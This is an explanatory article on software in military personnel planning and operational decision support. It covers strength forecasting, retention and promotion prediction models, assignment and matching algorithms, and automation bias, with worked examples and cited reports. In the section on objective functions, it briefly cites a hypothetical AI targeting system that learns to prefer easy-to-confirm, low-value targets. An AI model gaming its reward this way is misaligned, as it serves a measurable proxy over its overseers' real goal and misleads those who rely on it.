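# Automated planning, personnel allocation and decision support in armed forces: gains and failures

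## How armed forces assign people and plan operations, and what machines do

Armed forces use software to forecast how many people they will have, match people to posts, schedule the movement of troops and supplies, and draft and compare plans for operations. Most of these programs are decision support systems, which analyse information and produce forecasts, options or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The older tools are statistical forecasts and optimisation programs. Newer ones add large language models, AI models that are trained on large amounts of text and can draft, summarise and reason in language. Most of the public evidence on these tools comes from the United States, with some from Britain and less from elsewhere.

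The software supports two much older routines. Filling posts with people takes years. Turning a mission into orders may take a headquarters only hours.

### The personnel cycle

Personnel planners first decide which units the force needs and how many posts each unit should have, by rank and skill, within the total that the legislature will fund. Recruiters then enlist people, schools train them, personnel managers assign them to units, and boards select some for promotion. When people leave, their posts become vacant again. The U.S. Army War College's *Army Force Management Model* (2025) lists eight functions in the American version of this cycle, including pay and family welfare, and calls the authorised posts "spaces" and the people who fill them "faces".

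At any moment, some soldiers are unavailable to fill posts in units because they are in training, at school or travelling between posts. In the US Army, they have recently averaged about 13 per cent of total strength. At that rate, an army of 100,000 has about 87,000 people to put into units, and if its units contain 90,000 posts, it is about 3,000 short. When a specialty runs short, commands share the shortage, and exempting one command increases the shortage in the others.

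Unlike a company replacing a middle manager, an army that loses a major mostly cannot hire another from outside, because officers join at the bottom. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management* (2016) explains that the US services typically appoint new officers at the lowest rank and keep entry at higher ranks for professions such as doctors, lawyers and chaplains. Promotion to major comes after about ten years of service, to lieutenant colonel after about sixteen and to colonel after about twenty-two. The law caps the number of officers at each of these ranks, and an officer whom promotion boards pass over twice for the next rank normally has to leave. With few exceptions, the new majors of 2026 therefore come from the lieutenants of about 2016 who are still serving.

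*Army Officer Shortages* (Congressional Research Service, 2006) reported that the US Army expected to be nearly 3,000 officers short in fiscal year 2007, with the worst gaps among senior captains and majors with 11 to 17 years' service. The report estimated that it took ten years to develop a major, or fourteen for one who came through the military academy or university officer training, so Congress could not fix the shortage quickly. Promoting captains early would have filled the majors' posts but created the same shortage among captains.

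Britain has had the same problem. The National Audit Office's *Ensuring sufficient skilled military personnel* (2018) described a "base-fed" force, which recruits at the lowest ranks and develops skill over time. The Navy could need 12 years to produce a chief petty officer. Between 2010 and 2015 the Ministry of Defence made 12,130 trained regulars redundant, about half of them from engineering, logistics and aircrew trades that were short of people by 2018. The ministry spent £664 million on recruitment and retention payments over five years, but still expected 96 of its 102 shortage trades to remain short five years later. *Armed Forces* (Coaker, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported that intake had risen 13 per cent in a year and exceeded departures for the first time in four years, although a sailor in that intake could take until about 2038 to become a chief petty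 officer.

Civilians now have more ways to join above the lowest officer rank. *Army revamps direct commissioning program to accelerate recruitment* (Lincoln, 2025) describes a US Army scheme that appoints civilians with specialised skills at any rank from second lieutenant to colonel and aims to do so in about six months. The scheme may well help the army recruit cyber specialists. Critics doubt that direct entry suits fighting posts, where an officer needs long familiarity with military equipment, tactics and decision-making. For most posts, therefore, a mistake in this year's recruiting target will cause a gap in the middle ranks a decade later, which is why armed forces put so much effort into forecasting.

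### From a mission to an order

A commander plans with a staff, the officers and others at a headquarters who gather information, prepare plans and coordinate their execution. The US Army gives its staffs a set method called the military decision-making process. ArmyStudyGuide's *Military Decision Making Process MDMP* lists seven steps, from receiving the mission to producing the orders. Most of the thinking happens in the five steps between.

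Suppose a brigade receives an order to take a bridge by Friday. In mission analysis, the staff work out what the order requires, what the brigade has, what the ground and the enemy are like, and which facts they lack. They then develop courses of action, which are candidate plans stating who does what, where, when and with what. One might send the whole brigade up the main road, while another might send two battalions round by a ford as the third keeps the defenders busy at the bridge. The officers analyse each plan in a wargame, talking through it move by move with someone playing the enemy, and note where the brigade would run out of time, fuel or troops. They compare the remaining plans against criteria such as speed and expected losses, and recommend one. The commander approves it, changes it or sends the staff back to work.

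Doctrine treats the process as iterative, according to The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)*, and a staff at war may repeat it every day. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, on large-scale combat operations, matches a division's daily meetings to the steps: a morning update serves as mission analysis, a working group develops courses of action, a later briefing obtains approval, and short orders go out to the units.

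The method is demanding. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a handbook meant to reverse poor planning trends at the Army's training centres, where staffs did better if they had practised the process beforehand. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early errors cause more trouble as planning goes on. If a program generates courses of action from a faulty mission analysis, its answers will be tidy but address the wrong problem.

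Allied armies plan in much the same way. The British Army, for example, uses the Combat Estimate, a sequence of seven questions that starts with the situation and the task and ends with the control measures the plan needs. In *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, Hochfellner (2026) describes military planning as structured deduction, but adds that higher-level planning also draws on experience, creativity and judgement. Hochfellner gives the example of a commander who reinforces one line of advance and wins locally, but exhausts the force elsewhere.

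### Five kinds of output

Armed forces can use software at many points in these routines. The kind of result it produces determines what a person has to do with it.

The US Army's Officer Forecasting Model, which runs in Excel, projects the number of officers at each rank, month by month, for at least seven years ahead. Planners use it to set recruiting and promotion targets. They find out how accurate a projection was when the month it covers arrives.

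A match pairs people with posts. When someone applies to enlist in the US Army, an algorithm in its REQUEST system compares the applicant's test scores, physical results and preferences with the Army's needs and the open training places. The applicant can accept or decline the job offered. Overriding a finished match is harder for a personnel manager, because moving one person into a post usually means moving another out.

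A schedule puts tasks in order and assigns each one a time, a vehicle or a crew. Transport staff check it against what they know of the roads, ports and airfields, issue it, and revise the schedule when an aircraft breaks down.

Some programs produce several courses of action for the same mission, an approach the US Air Force has tried in planning experiments. The staff can amend these options, discard some, add their own and wargame the rest, but a plan the software left out is the hardest for them to notice.

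A recommendation ranks the options or picks one. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The new option involves a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. The example shows how one product can deliver several kinds of output within minutes, each needing a different check. Systems of this general type are in use, including the US military's Maven Smart System.

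### Objective functions and constraints

Optimisation programs produce many matches and schedules, and some plans. A designer gives such a program an objective function, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise, and a list of constraints, which are conditions that any plan or assignment must meet, such as a fuel limit or a required rank.

The table shows an example with three majors and three posts. For each pairing, it gives an invented cost of the move and a score out of ten for how well the major suits the post.

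| | Bridging post | Planning post | School post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major A | $2,000; not qualified | $10,000; fit 8 | $6,000; fit 3 |
| Major B | $8,000; fit 9 | $4,000; fit 2 | $9,000; fit 5 |
| Major C | $5,000; fit 6 | $3,000; fit 9 | $7,000; fit 2 |

Let x<sub>ij</sub> equal 1 if major i takes post j and 0 if not, and let c<sub>ij</sub> be the cost of that move. If the aim is to save money, the program minimizes the objective function, which is the sum of c<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs. The constraints are that each major takes one post, each post gets one major, and the bridging post goes to a qualified engineer.

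There are six possible assignments. The cheapest costs $13,000 but puts Major A in the bridging post, which the last constraint forbids. Of the four assignments that meet the constraints, the cheapest sends A to the school, B to planning and C to bridging, for $15,000. This is the optimum, and its total fit is 11. Swapping B and C costs $2,000 more and raises the total fit to 21. Most commanders would pay the $2,000, but the objective function doesn't include fit, so the program works correctly when it returns the cheaper answer every time.

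The US Army runs a far larger program of this type. According to the U.S. Army War College, its Enlisted Grade Model calculates how many people to recruit and promote each month to minimise the gap between the soldiers available to units and the posts at each rank. The usual constraint is the authorised total at the end of the fiscal year. Because that total applies to a single, often untypical day, a program with no other target could meet it on 30 September after having the wrong number of soldiers for the previous eleven months.

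Headcount totals can also hide skill shortages. In January 2018 the British forces had 5.7 per cent fewer trained regulars than they required, but in April 2017 the gap in the 102 shortage trades was 18 per cent. The National Audit Office found that the government had based the 2015 headcount targets mainly on negotiation over ambition, threats and money rather than on a detailed assessment of skills. An optimiser working to those targets could have met them with the wrong mix of skills. The US Army uses a separate model to project enlisted specialties, which guards against this mistake.

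Planners call a course of action feasible, or more loosely viable, if a force could carry it out within its constraints, but a feasible plan is not necessarily a good one. According to the Army's article on division planning, a good plan helps a force act well when something unforeseen happens. This is hard to express as a quantity to maximise, so designers choose something measurable, such as time or fuel. The substitution can be harder to spot in AI systems that learn from rewards. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a targeting system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm.

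### Advice, weapons and reliance

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, whereas a decision support system only gives advice. American policy reflects this distinction. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons but does not cover software that recommends targets or courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the distinction is falsely reassuring, because the software has already shaped the choice by the time a person makes it. Their argument is strongest for ranked recommendations under time pressure, and weak for a seven-year forecast of captains, which planners can examine at leisure. Many of the technical failures they list come from laboratory tests of AI models, and they claim only that such failures could plausibly occur in military use.

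The value of the human decision depends on how people treat the advice. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. A person commits an error of commission by following wrong advice, as when a staff sends lorries over a bridge that the routing software wrongly lists as strong enough. A person commits an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when nobody sends an engineer to inspect the bridge because the software shows no warning. The paper's civilian example is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on a faulty accounting system, despite substantial evidence of the fault.

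The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that is good enough to accept. For example, an assignment officer might rework every computer-made match by hand and end up with worse matches. Calibrated reliance means accepting or rejecting advice according to how likely it is to be right.

Calibrated reliance requires telling a tool's good advice from its bad, so an acceptance rate that matches the tool's accuracy does not demonstrate it. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. An officer who accepts all of them makes 20 errors of commission. A second officer, who knows the tool's record, accepts 80 but picks them at random. On average, that officer accepts 64 good recommendations and 16 bad ones, and rejects the other 16 good ones. To do better, the officer needs some sign of which recommendations are wrong, from the tool itself, from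 training or from an independent source, and enough time to use it.

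## Forecasting strength and predicting who will leave or do well

To forecast its strength, an armed force counts the people at each rank and estimates what share of them will stay, move up or leave within a year. It multiplies this year's numbers by these transition rates and adds recruits to get next year's numbers. Statisticians call this a Markov model. The basic version treats everyone at a rank alike, so it gives a major with one year at that rank the same chance of leaving as a major with eight. A semi-Markov model also accounts for time spent at the rank, but Škulj and colleagues (2008) warn that the extra detail makes its rates harder to estimate reliably. They refer readers to Bartholomew, Forbes and McClean's textbook *Statistical techniques for manpower planning* (1991) for the many other variants.

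Take an invented army with 1,000 junior officers, 400 majors and 150 lieutenant colonels. Each year 8 per cent of the junior officers become majors and 10 per cent leave. Among the majors, 10 per cent become lieutenant colonels and 8 per cent leave. Of the lieutenant colonels, 15 per cent leave. If J, M and L stand for the numbers at each rank and R for the number of recruits, then:

- next year's junior officers = 0.82J + R
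- next year's majors = 0.08J + 0.82M
- next year's lieutenant colonels = 0.10M + 0.85L

Before recruiting, the army will have 820 junior officers, 408 majors (328 who stay and 80 new ones) and an average of 167.5 lieutenant colonels. It needs 180 recruits to get back to 1,000 junior officers. If junior losses rise from 10 to 14 per cent, it will have 780 junior officers and need 220 recruits.

### How a shortage moves up the ranks

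Suppose junior losses rise to 14 per cent and stay there, but nobody notices and the army keeps recruiting 180 officers a year. The table shows how far each rank falls below the original forecast.

| Years after losses rise | Junior officers | Majors | Lieutenant colonels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 71 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 129 | 21 | 2 |
| 10 | 167 | 50 | 14 |

In year ten the army could refill the junior ranks at once by recruiting 350 people, nearly twice the usual number, if its schools could train them. The shortage of majors would still grow for another year and then take three or four more years to halve. In these equations a recruit can become a major the following year, but in a real army it takes about ten years, so the shortage reaches the majors later, when it is harder to repair.

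Canada deliberately shrank its armed forces after the Cold War. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *National Defence—Recruitment and Retention of Military Personnel* (2002), the Canadian Forces recruited 14,700 people between 1994 and 2000, while about 31,500 left. In 1996 the defence department's own researchers warned that the cut could leave too few skilled people to promote by 2003. By 2001 the forces had 3,300 vacancies in 72 occupations and a surplus of 900 people in 21 others. The destroyer HMCS Huron had been tied up since October 2000, partly because there weren't enough skilled sailors. The auditors thought it might take as long as 30 years to restore a stable spread of ages and ranks.

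The forecast was good, but management went ahead with the cut anyway. Heavy recruiting was slow to help. In a 2006 follow-up, the Auditor General of Canada found that about 20,000 new recruits had raised the number of people trained and available for duty by only about 700.

### Choosing how many people to recruit and promote

Planners can also start from the strength they want and work out the promotions and recruitment needed to reach it. Suppose the invented army has posts for 1,000 junior officers, 400 majors and 150 lieutenant colonels. At the original loss rates, 154.5 officers leave during the year. The usual promotion rates would produce 8 more majors and 17.5 more lieutenant colonels than the army has posts for. Promoting 54.5 junior officers and 22.5 majors instead, and recruiting 154.5 people, fills every rank exactly.

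When the targets conflict, planners can use linear programming, which finds the best value of an objective function when that function and all the constraints are weighted sums. Suppose the officer school can take only 140 recruits. The army will then be 14.5 officers short whatever it does, and the weights in the objective function determine which rank is short. If a missing junior officer has the lowest weight, the program still promotes 54.5 junior officers and leaves 985.5 in the junior ranks. If a missing major has the lowest weight, it promotes only 40 and leaves 385.5 majors. Empty junior posts can seem to do the least harm over a single year, so a planning program has to cover several years at once.

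By 1980, the US Army was using a system called ELIM-COMPLIP to project strength, gains and losses over seven years (*Improving Strength Forecasts*, 1980). A goal program, which is a linear program that minimises the distance from several targets, then found the intake that would keep units as close as possible to the strength they needed. Senior officials credited the system with saving more than $100 million a year and helping the Army to grow from 13 divisions to 16. Their estimate of its value does not measure how accurate the forecasts were, and other changes could have contributed to the growth. The Army later replaced the system with newer models, including its Enlisted Grade Model.

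Simulation accounts for chance, which the equations leave out. A program gives each junior officer a 10 per cent chance of leaving, rather than removing exactly 10 per cent of them, and repeats the year thousands of times. Losses average 100, but in about a quarter of the runs they fall below 90 or exceed 110. Recruiting 180 people leaves the army short in nearly half of the runs, and recruiting 195 leaves it short in about one in twenty. The calculation assumes that officers leave independently of one another, but many leave together when airlines or technology companies are hiring, so the true uncertainty is larger.

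### How accurate the forecasts have been

Simple flow forecasts work well for about a year. *The Accuracy of Simple Enlisted Force Forecasts* (Grissmer, 1985) tested forecasts made one, three and five years ahead against the enlisted strength of all four US services from 1971 to 1980. The short-term forecasts were reasonably accurate, but some groups had very large errors over the longer term, and the pattern of error was much the same in every service. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer also recommended the office's newer model, which uses six years of data, for short-term forecasts only, in testimony on openparliament.ca.

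Some forecasting errors come from undocumented methods and faulty records rather than from the mathematics. *Endstrength* (Hattiangadi, Kimble and colleagues, 2005) found that the US Marine Corps had no documented method for forecasting losses, although it spent almost 60 per cent of its budget on people. New planners learned what they could from their predecessors and sometimes invented their own methods. One mistake in 2001–02 cost $200 million, which the Corps had to take from its operations and maintenance funds. The personnel records also contained errors, such as two desertions by the same Marine with no return in between. The researchers documented the process, built a checklist and gave planners a way to test the effect of higher losses. They also found that adding planned retirements and the unemployment rate could improve retirement forecasts.

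More recently, Jain, Dennis and colleagues (2022) at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation sponsored mainly by the Pentagon, tried to forecast how many people would leave each specialty in the US Air National Guard. The Guard, a reserve force with about 90,000 enlisted airmen, has to request training places up to five years ahead, and its airmen sometimes wait a year to start. *Forecasting Demand for Air National Guard Enlisted Initial and Technical Schooling* reports the forecasts' errors in detail.

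The researchers trained a machine-learning model on personnel records from 2005 to 2015 and applied it to everyone serving in 2016. It estimated each airman's chance of still being in service one to five years later. A Markov model then estimated which specialty the airman would have moved to by then. The researchers summed these probabilities to get the expected number of leavers from each specialty, then compared it with the actual number.

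The forecast share of leavers was off by 3 percentage points at one year, 12 points at five years and 7 points on average. Extrapolating each specialty's past rates gave an average error of 23 points, so Jain and colleagues report a 70 per cent improvement. The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. Extrapolation was slightly more accurate at one year, but by the fifth year it was off by 43 points. Only 39 per cent of the airmen had left by then, so a forecast that nobody would leave might have done about as well. The model's own errors are more useful than the comparison, and an error of 12 points matters when planners have to book a specialty's training places five years ahead.

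### Scoring individuals

The Guard model starts by scoring each person, and armed forces can use these individual scores as well as their total. *A New Military Retention Prediction Model* (Pechacek, Gelder and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version for all the US services, which used more than 600 fields on career history, family, pay and deployments. It was trained on about 169,000 people and tested on others. Given two people, one of whom left within a year, the model correctly identified the leaver 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Over four years, the figure was 80 per cent.

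It is easier to pick which of two people is more likely to leave than to predict who will leave. *Retention Prediction Model* (Gelder, Marcusse and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a US Army version of the model, tested on officers serving in September 2019. The model predicted that 3,933 officers would leave within a year, and 3,533 of them (90 per cent) did. But 6,000 officers left in all, so it missed 2,467. Over three years, 78 per cent of the officers it predicted would leave did so, but they made up only 39 per cent of all who left. The model's inputs included each officer's projected end of service and other administrative codes that the researchers list as direct indicators of exit, so part of the one-year result comes from departures that were already on record.

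The Guard model did worse at this task. It flagged 9,845 airmen as likely to leave within a year, of whom 4,016 left, and it missed another 3,811. It was right about 89 per cent of all airmen, but 91 per cent of them stayed, so predicting that everyone would stay would have been more accurate while identifying none of those who left. Jain and colleagues suggest that data on civilian careers would help, since a part-time airman's main job often determines whether the airman can keep serving.

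This is the base-rate problem. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 soldiers, 800 will leave early. A model correctly flags 70 per cent of the leavers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the stayers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will leave early | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Will stay | 1,840 | 7,360 | 9,200 |
| Total | 2,400 | 7,600 | 10,000 |

Only 23 per cent of the 2,400 flagged soldiers will leave. The model classifies most soldiers correctly, but so many soldiers stay that a modest error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

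Whether 23 per cent is good enough depends on how the army uses the list. Suppose it offers every flagged soldier $10,000 to stay, and this persuades a quarter of those who would otherwise have left. The army would spend $24 million to keep 140 soldiers, or about $171,000 each. Offering the bonus to all 10,000 soldiers would keep 200, at $500,000 each, so targeting the bonus is far better value even with a flag this weak. Using the flag to refuse people a training course would be much harder to defend, because 77 per cent of those refused would have stayed.

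Errors about individuals matter less in forecasts for a group. If 100 sergeants each have a one in five chance of leaving, a planner can expect about 20 vacancies without knowing who will leave. Gelder and colleagues therefore recommend using their model to spot future shortages by occupation or rank, and warn that using it to manage individual careers is risky.

### Learning from past boards

Predicting who will do well is harder than predicting who will leave, because good performance is a matter of judgement rather than a plain fact like a departure. Personnel files also cannot show how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. Designers therefore usually train their models on promotion board decisions.

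RAND, an American research organisation, built such a model for the US Air Force. In *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) used the text of officers' performance reports to predict promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores that boards gave officers competing for military education. Simple models that checked whether certain words were present did about as well as deep learning, because the reports use a narrow, conventional vocabulary. Users could also see which phrases raised or lowered a score in the simple models, and experienced raters recognised those phrases. Schulker told Federal News Network that the aim was to score a record as a human judge would.

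Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers*, extended the tool to senior enlisted airmen and added career data from administrative records. They report that it predicts milestones such as promotion with high accuracy, and they recommend that the Air Force adopt it. But accuracy here means agreement with earlier boards, so an accurate model will also undervalue officers with unusual careers if those boards did.

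The US Army has already used this kind of model to decide who gets considered. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations for battalion commander* (2023) reports that an algorithm processed the files of all the regular officers who wanted to compete for battalion command and produced the list of those to invite for assessment. This took less than 18 hours, compared with up to eight weeks when people did it.

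One year, the algorithm left out military intelligence officers. Major General Hope Rampy, head of the Army's personnel command, blamed the wording of evaluation reports in certain branches, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to 'augment' selection process*. Staff had to add more than 30 officers by hand. In the most recent run they added only a handful, which Rampy attributed to training on newer data.

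The error was easy to see because it affected a whole branch. If the algorithm had passed over one good officer in ten across every branch, the list would have looked normal. To find errors like that, a personnel command can compare invitation rates by branch, sex and ethnic group with those of earlier years. It can also give a random sample of rejected files to a board that does not know the scores, since checking only the officers on the list would miss everyone the algorithm wrongly left off.

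The Army began piloting software on promotion boards for non-commissioned officers in 2025. MeriTalk reports that the pilot is part of a wider reform of promotion boards, and that the software will screen out candidates who are not really competitive so the board has more time for the rest. Officials told Task & Purpose that people could override the computer at each step and that the scoring ignored a soldier's branch and any hint of ethnicity in the name. Hiding the branch is a sensible precaution, but it would probably not have helped the intelligence officers, whose branch was evident from the language of their reports.

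The Army says it needs further authority from Congress before it can screen officers for promotion in this way. However, Pentagon policy has let officer promotion boards consider automated computer summaries of a candidate's record since 2013, according to IDA. MyBaseGuide reports that in May 2026 David Wolfe, the Air Force's most senior enlisted leader, disclosed that the service was also testing automation to screen and rank both officers and enlisted candidates.

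*Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing tools like these for accuracy, fairness and explainability. It would let a service gradually increase either the importance of the decision or the model's influence over it. A companion RAND volume, *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management*, applied the tests to promotion and education boards. The Army started fairly high on this scale of importance and influence. Its algorithm did not choose battalion commanders, but an officer it left out had no chance of selection unless someone noticed.

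### When conditions change

Every model described so far assumes that people will go on behaving as they did in the data. An IDA model of enlistment forecast accurately for each US service in 2001 but overpredicted when conditions changed. During the recession that followed, it predicted more Army enlistments than occurred. IDA explains that the Army had met its goals and did not need to sign up everyone who was willing. Later, as deaths in Iraq rose and public support for the war fell, the model overpredicted again because fewer people wanted to join.

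Its designers added measures of the war and used separate equations for years when the Army meets its goal and years when it falls short. The new version forecast accurately over twelve months in a test on 2011, but it may not do so in another unusual decade.

Retention models have the same weakness. Gelder and colleagues found that deployment was an important predictor of whether US Army officers stayed between 2008 and 2016, but it has since become much less useful. Jain and colleagues' results depended on which years they used to estimate moves between specialties. Military Periscope's *Attrition Rate Hits New High, Documents Show* (2022) reports that a briefing for Canada's chief of the defence staff put departures after the pandemic at "likely 1,000 higher than forecast". A change in training can make a model unreliable as easily as a change in the economy. IDA gives the example of a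 new curriculum or grading standard, after which recruits' characteristics no longer relate to their results as they did before.

When a rate changes, forecasts based on the old rate are repeatedly too high or repeatedly too low. In the invented army, planners who expect 10 per cent of the junior officers to leave should count about 50 losses in six months. If the rate is actually 14 per cent, they will count about 70, which is nearly three standard deviations above the forecast and very unlikely to be chance. They could then raise recruiting before the year ended, and the shortage in the earlier table would never reach the majors. Planners in a real army would have to count each trade separately.

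A forecast that people act on is harder to judge. In *Developing an Air Force Retention Early Warning System* (2021), Schulker, Harrington and colleagues built a prototype to warn of shortages early enough for the Air Force to prevent them. If it forecasts a shortage of 100 mechanics and the Air Force pays bonuses that keep them, the shortage never occurs and the forecast looks wrong. A forecast about an individual can also help cause the departure it predicts, and then look right. For example, a commander who hears that a sergeant will probably leave may give a training course to someone else, and the sergeant may then leave because of that decision.

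Ordinary accuracy figures cannot separate these cases from real errors and successes. Planners need a record of what they did about each warning. Where it is fair, they can also offer a bonus to randomly chosen groups and compare the results with those of groups not offered one. Soldiers may also react to the model. If a high predicted risk of leaving earns a bonus, they have a reason to appear likely to leave. Gelder and colleagues list such unintended incentives among the reasons not to manage individual careers by score.

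Some models try to represent how people react to a change in policy. CNA (2026), the research organisation that also studied the Marine Corps' forecasts, describes a retention model in which people weigh the pay and incentives they expect at several points in a career. CNA, which is describing its own product, says that this isolates the effect of a new policy better than a purely predictive model can. The approach is suited to estimating the effect of raising a bonus, which a model trained only on past bonuses predicts badly. However, it depends on assumptions about how people make choices.

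### The record of human boards

Human boards also have faults, and the models inherit some of them. Starting in 2020, the US services removed photographs from the files that boards see, and the Army also hid names and most other identifying details. RAND found that more officers from ethnic minorities were promoted in the next few years, according to Navy Times' *Ditching promotion file photos may have helped minorities, report says* (2023). RAND called the evidence preliminary, and removing photographs was only one of several changes, so it may not explain the whole rise. If it explains any of the rise, earlier boards were holding back some good officers, and a model trained on those boards' decisions would have learned to do the same.

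Promotion boards can also struggle with careers that do not fit the usual pattern. The Army sends about 20 officers a year to study machine learning for two years and then build software for two more. Before a promotion board in January 2026, the Modern War Institute urged the Army to fix how the promotion system treated them. A model trained on past promotions would probably not help, because it would have very few such careers to learn from.

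Another problem, according to Rampy, is that enlisted boards must read and rank thousands of files, including those of soldiers with no realistic chance of promotion. Screening by fixed rules, such as whether a soldier has completed a required course, would remove much of this work at little risk, provided the records are correct. Automatically scoring the prose of evaluation reports would be a much bigger change.

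Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense Through Fairness*, accept that algorithms can introduce bias but do not think that leaving decisions to people alone is better. They argue that a force can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet a standard of fairness. For example, an auditor can run the same file through a model twice, changing only the candidate's sex, which is impossible with a board that has already read the file. This advantage exists only if somebody runs the audit, and it was people checking a list who found the missing intelligence officers.

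The published accuracy figures measure how well the models reproduce the boards' decisions, so they cannot show whether boards or models choose better officers. A fairer test would have a board and a model score the same candidates separately, then follow the careers of the candidates they disagreed on. Even then, the Army would not learn how the candidates it turned down would have performed in command.

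## Matching people to posts

Once planners know how many majors they will have, someone has to assign each one to a post. Personnel managers have traditionally done this by hand. Software can do it by finding the set of assignments with the best total score, or by finding one in which no officer and unit would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The two methods can produce different assignments from the same preferences.

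Take three officers who list three posts in order of preference:

| Officer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | X | Z | Y |
| C | Y | X | Z |

The unit with post X ranks the officers B, A, C. The unit with post Y ranks them A, C, B, and the unit with post Z will take anyone.

### Minimum-cost assignment

The earlier example of the three majors was a minimum-cost assignment, with the price of each move as the cost. Here the officer's ranking of the post replaces the price, so a first choice counts as 1 and a third choice as 3. Three officers can fill three posts in six ways, but ten can fill ten posts in more than 3.6 million, so a program needs a way to find the best assignment without checking every one.

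The best-known shortcut, the Hungarian method, starts by subtracting the lowest cost in each row from everything in that row. Every officer has a first choice, so each row goes down by 1. The method then does the same for each column. Nobody put Z first, so the lowest cost left in that column is 1, and the whole column goes down by 1. These costs remain:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
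| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The program now looks for three zeros, no two in the same row or column, and finds A–X, B–Z and C–Y. Every complete assignment uses one number from each row and each column, so the subtractions lower every total by the same amount, 4, and do not change which is lowest. No assignment can therefore total less than 4, and this one totals exactly 4. Larger problems may have too few usable zeros at first. The program then covers all the zeros with the fewest possible lines through rows and columns, subtracts the smallest uncovered number from every uncovered cell, adds it to every cell where two lines cross, and looks again.

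Two officers get their first choice and B gets a second choice. But B would rather have X, which went to A, and the unit with X would rather have B than A, so B and that unit would change the match if they could. The assignment method did not account for the units' preferences.

### Deferred acceptance

In deferred acceptance, one side proposes in order of preference and the other provisionally holds its best offer until no proposals remain. When the officers propose, it runs like this:

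1. A and B apply for X, and C applies for Y. The unit with X holds B and rejects A. The unit with Y holds C.
2. A applies for Y. That unit prefers A to C, so it holds A and releases C.
3. C applies for X, but the unit there prefers B.
4. C applies for Z and gets it. Nobody is left without a post, so the provisional matches become final.

The result is A–Y, B–X and C–Z, with a total rank of 6. The matching is stable because no officer and unit would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. A would rather have X, but X's unit prefers B. C would rather have X or Y, but neither unit would give up its officer for C.

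Stability here gives people lower choices overall, and C loses most, falling from a first choice to a third. Adding the units' rankings to the total that the program minimises would not reliably produce a stable arrangement, because three arrangements tie for the lowest combined total and only one of them is stable.

### Who gains by misstating preferences

Officers gain nothing by misstating their preferences in this procedure, because a failed application does not hurt their chances at the next post on their list. A applied for X first, was rejected, and still got Y, although C had applied for Y earlier. If units made their decisions final in each round, C would have kept Y and A would have ended up with Z, so A would have done better to list Y first. Minimum-cost assignment can also reward misstated preferences. If B falsely ranks Z last, two arrangements tie at 5, and one of them gives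 B post X.

Units, unlike officers, can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The procedure gives each officer the best post that officer could have in any stable matching, which can leave units with officers they prefer less. Suppose officer D prefers post P to post Q and officer E prefers Q to P, while P's unit prefers E and Q's unit prefers D. With honest lists, both officers get their first choice and both units get their second. If P's unit leaves D off its list, as if D were unacceptable, D applies for Q, Q's unit releases E, and E applies for P, so P's unit gets the officer it wanted. A rule that adds missing officers to the bottom of each list blocks this trick, but in a larger market a unit can sometimes get the same result by falsely ranking D below a third applicant.

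The promise to officers also holds only if a unit's ranking of an officer does not depend on how the officer ranks the unit. This condition turned out to matter a great deal in practice.

### The US Army's talent marketplace

The US Army matches most of its officers to posts through the Army Talent Alignment Process (ATAP). The *Army Commanders Guide to Talent Alignment 2019* (U.S. Army, 2019) describes it as a regulated market in which an algorithm matches available officers with approved posts. Sherwood (2024), in *Officers*, explains that the Army runs two cycles a year for active-duty officers, each covering six months of moves. Before each cycle, officials meet to decide which vacancies the Army will try to fill, following guidance that gives some units priority.

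The 101st Airborne Division published the dates for the cycle covering moves between April and September 2026. Units settled their requirements in July and August 2025, and the market was open from 24 September to 5 November. Officials reviewed the posts halfway through that period and again the week after the market closed.

While the market is open, officers and units exchange information, hold interviews if they wish and rank each other. They cannot see each other's rankings, and personnel managers may not reveal them. However, the software shows a unit when an officer has ranked one of its posts in the top 10 per cent of those available, and shows an officer when a unit has ranked them at all. Both sides can change their lists until the last day.

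About one in ten officers has a special consideration, such as a spouse in the forces or a relative who needs particular care. Managers place these officers first, without the algorithm. They then run the algorithm for everyone else and check the results, for example to make sure that only qualified officers go to posts that involve training others.

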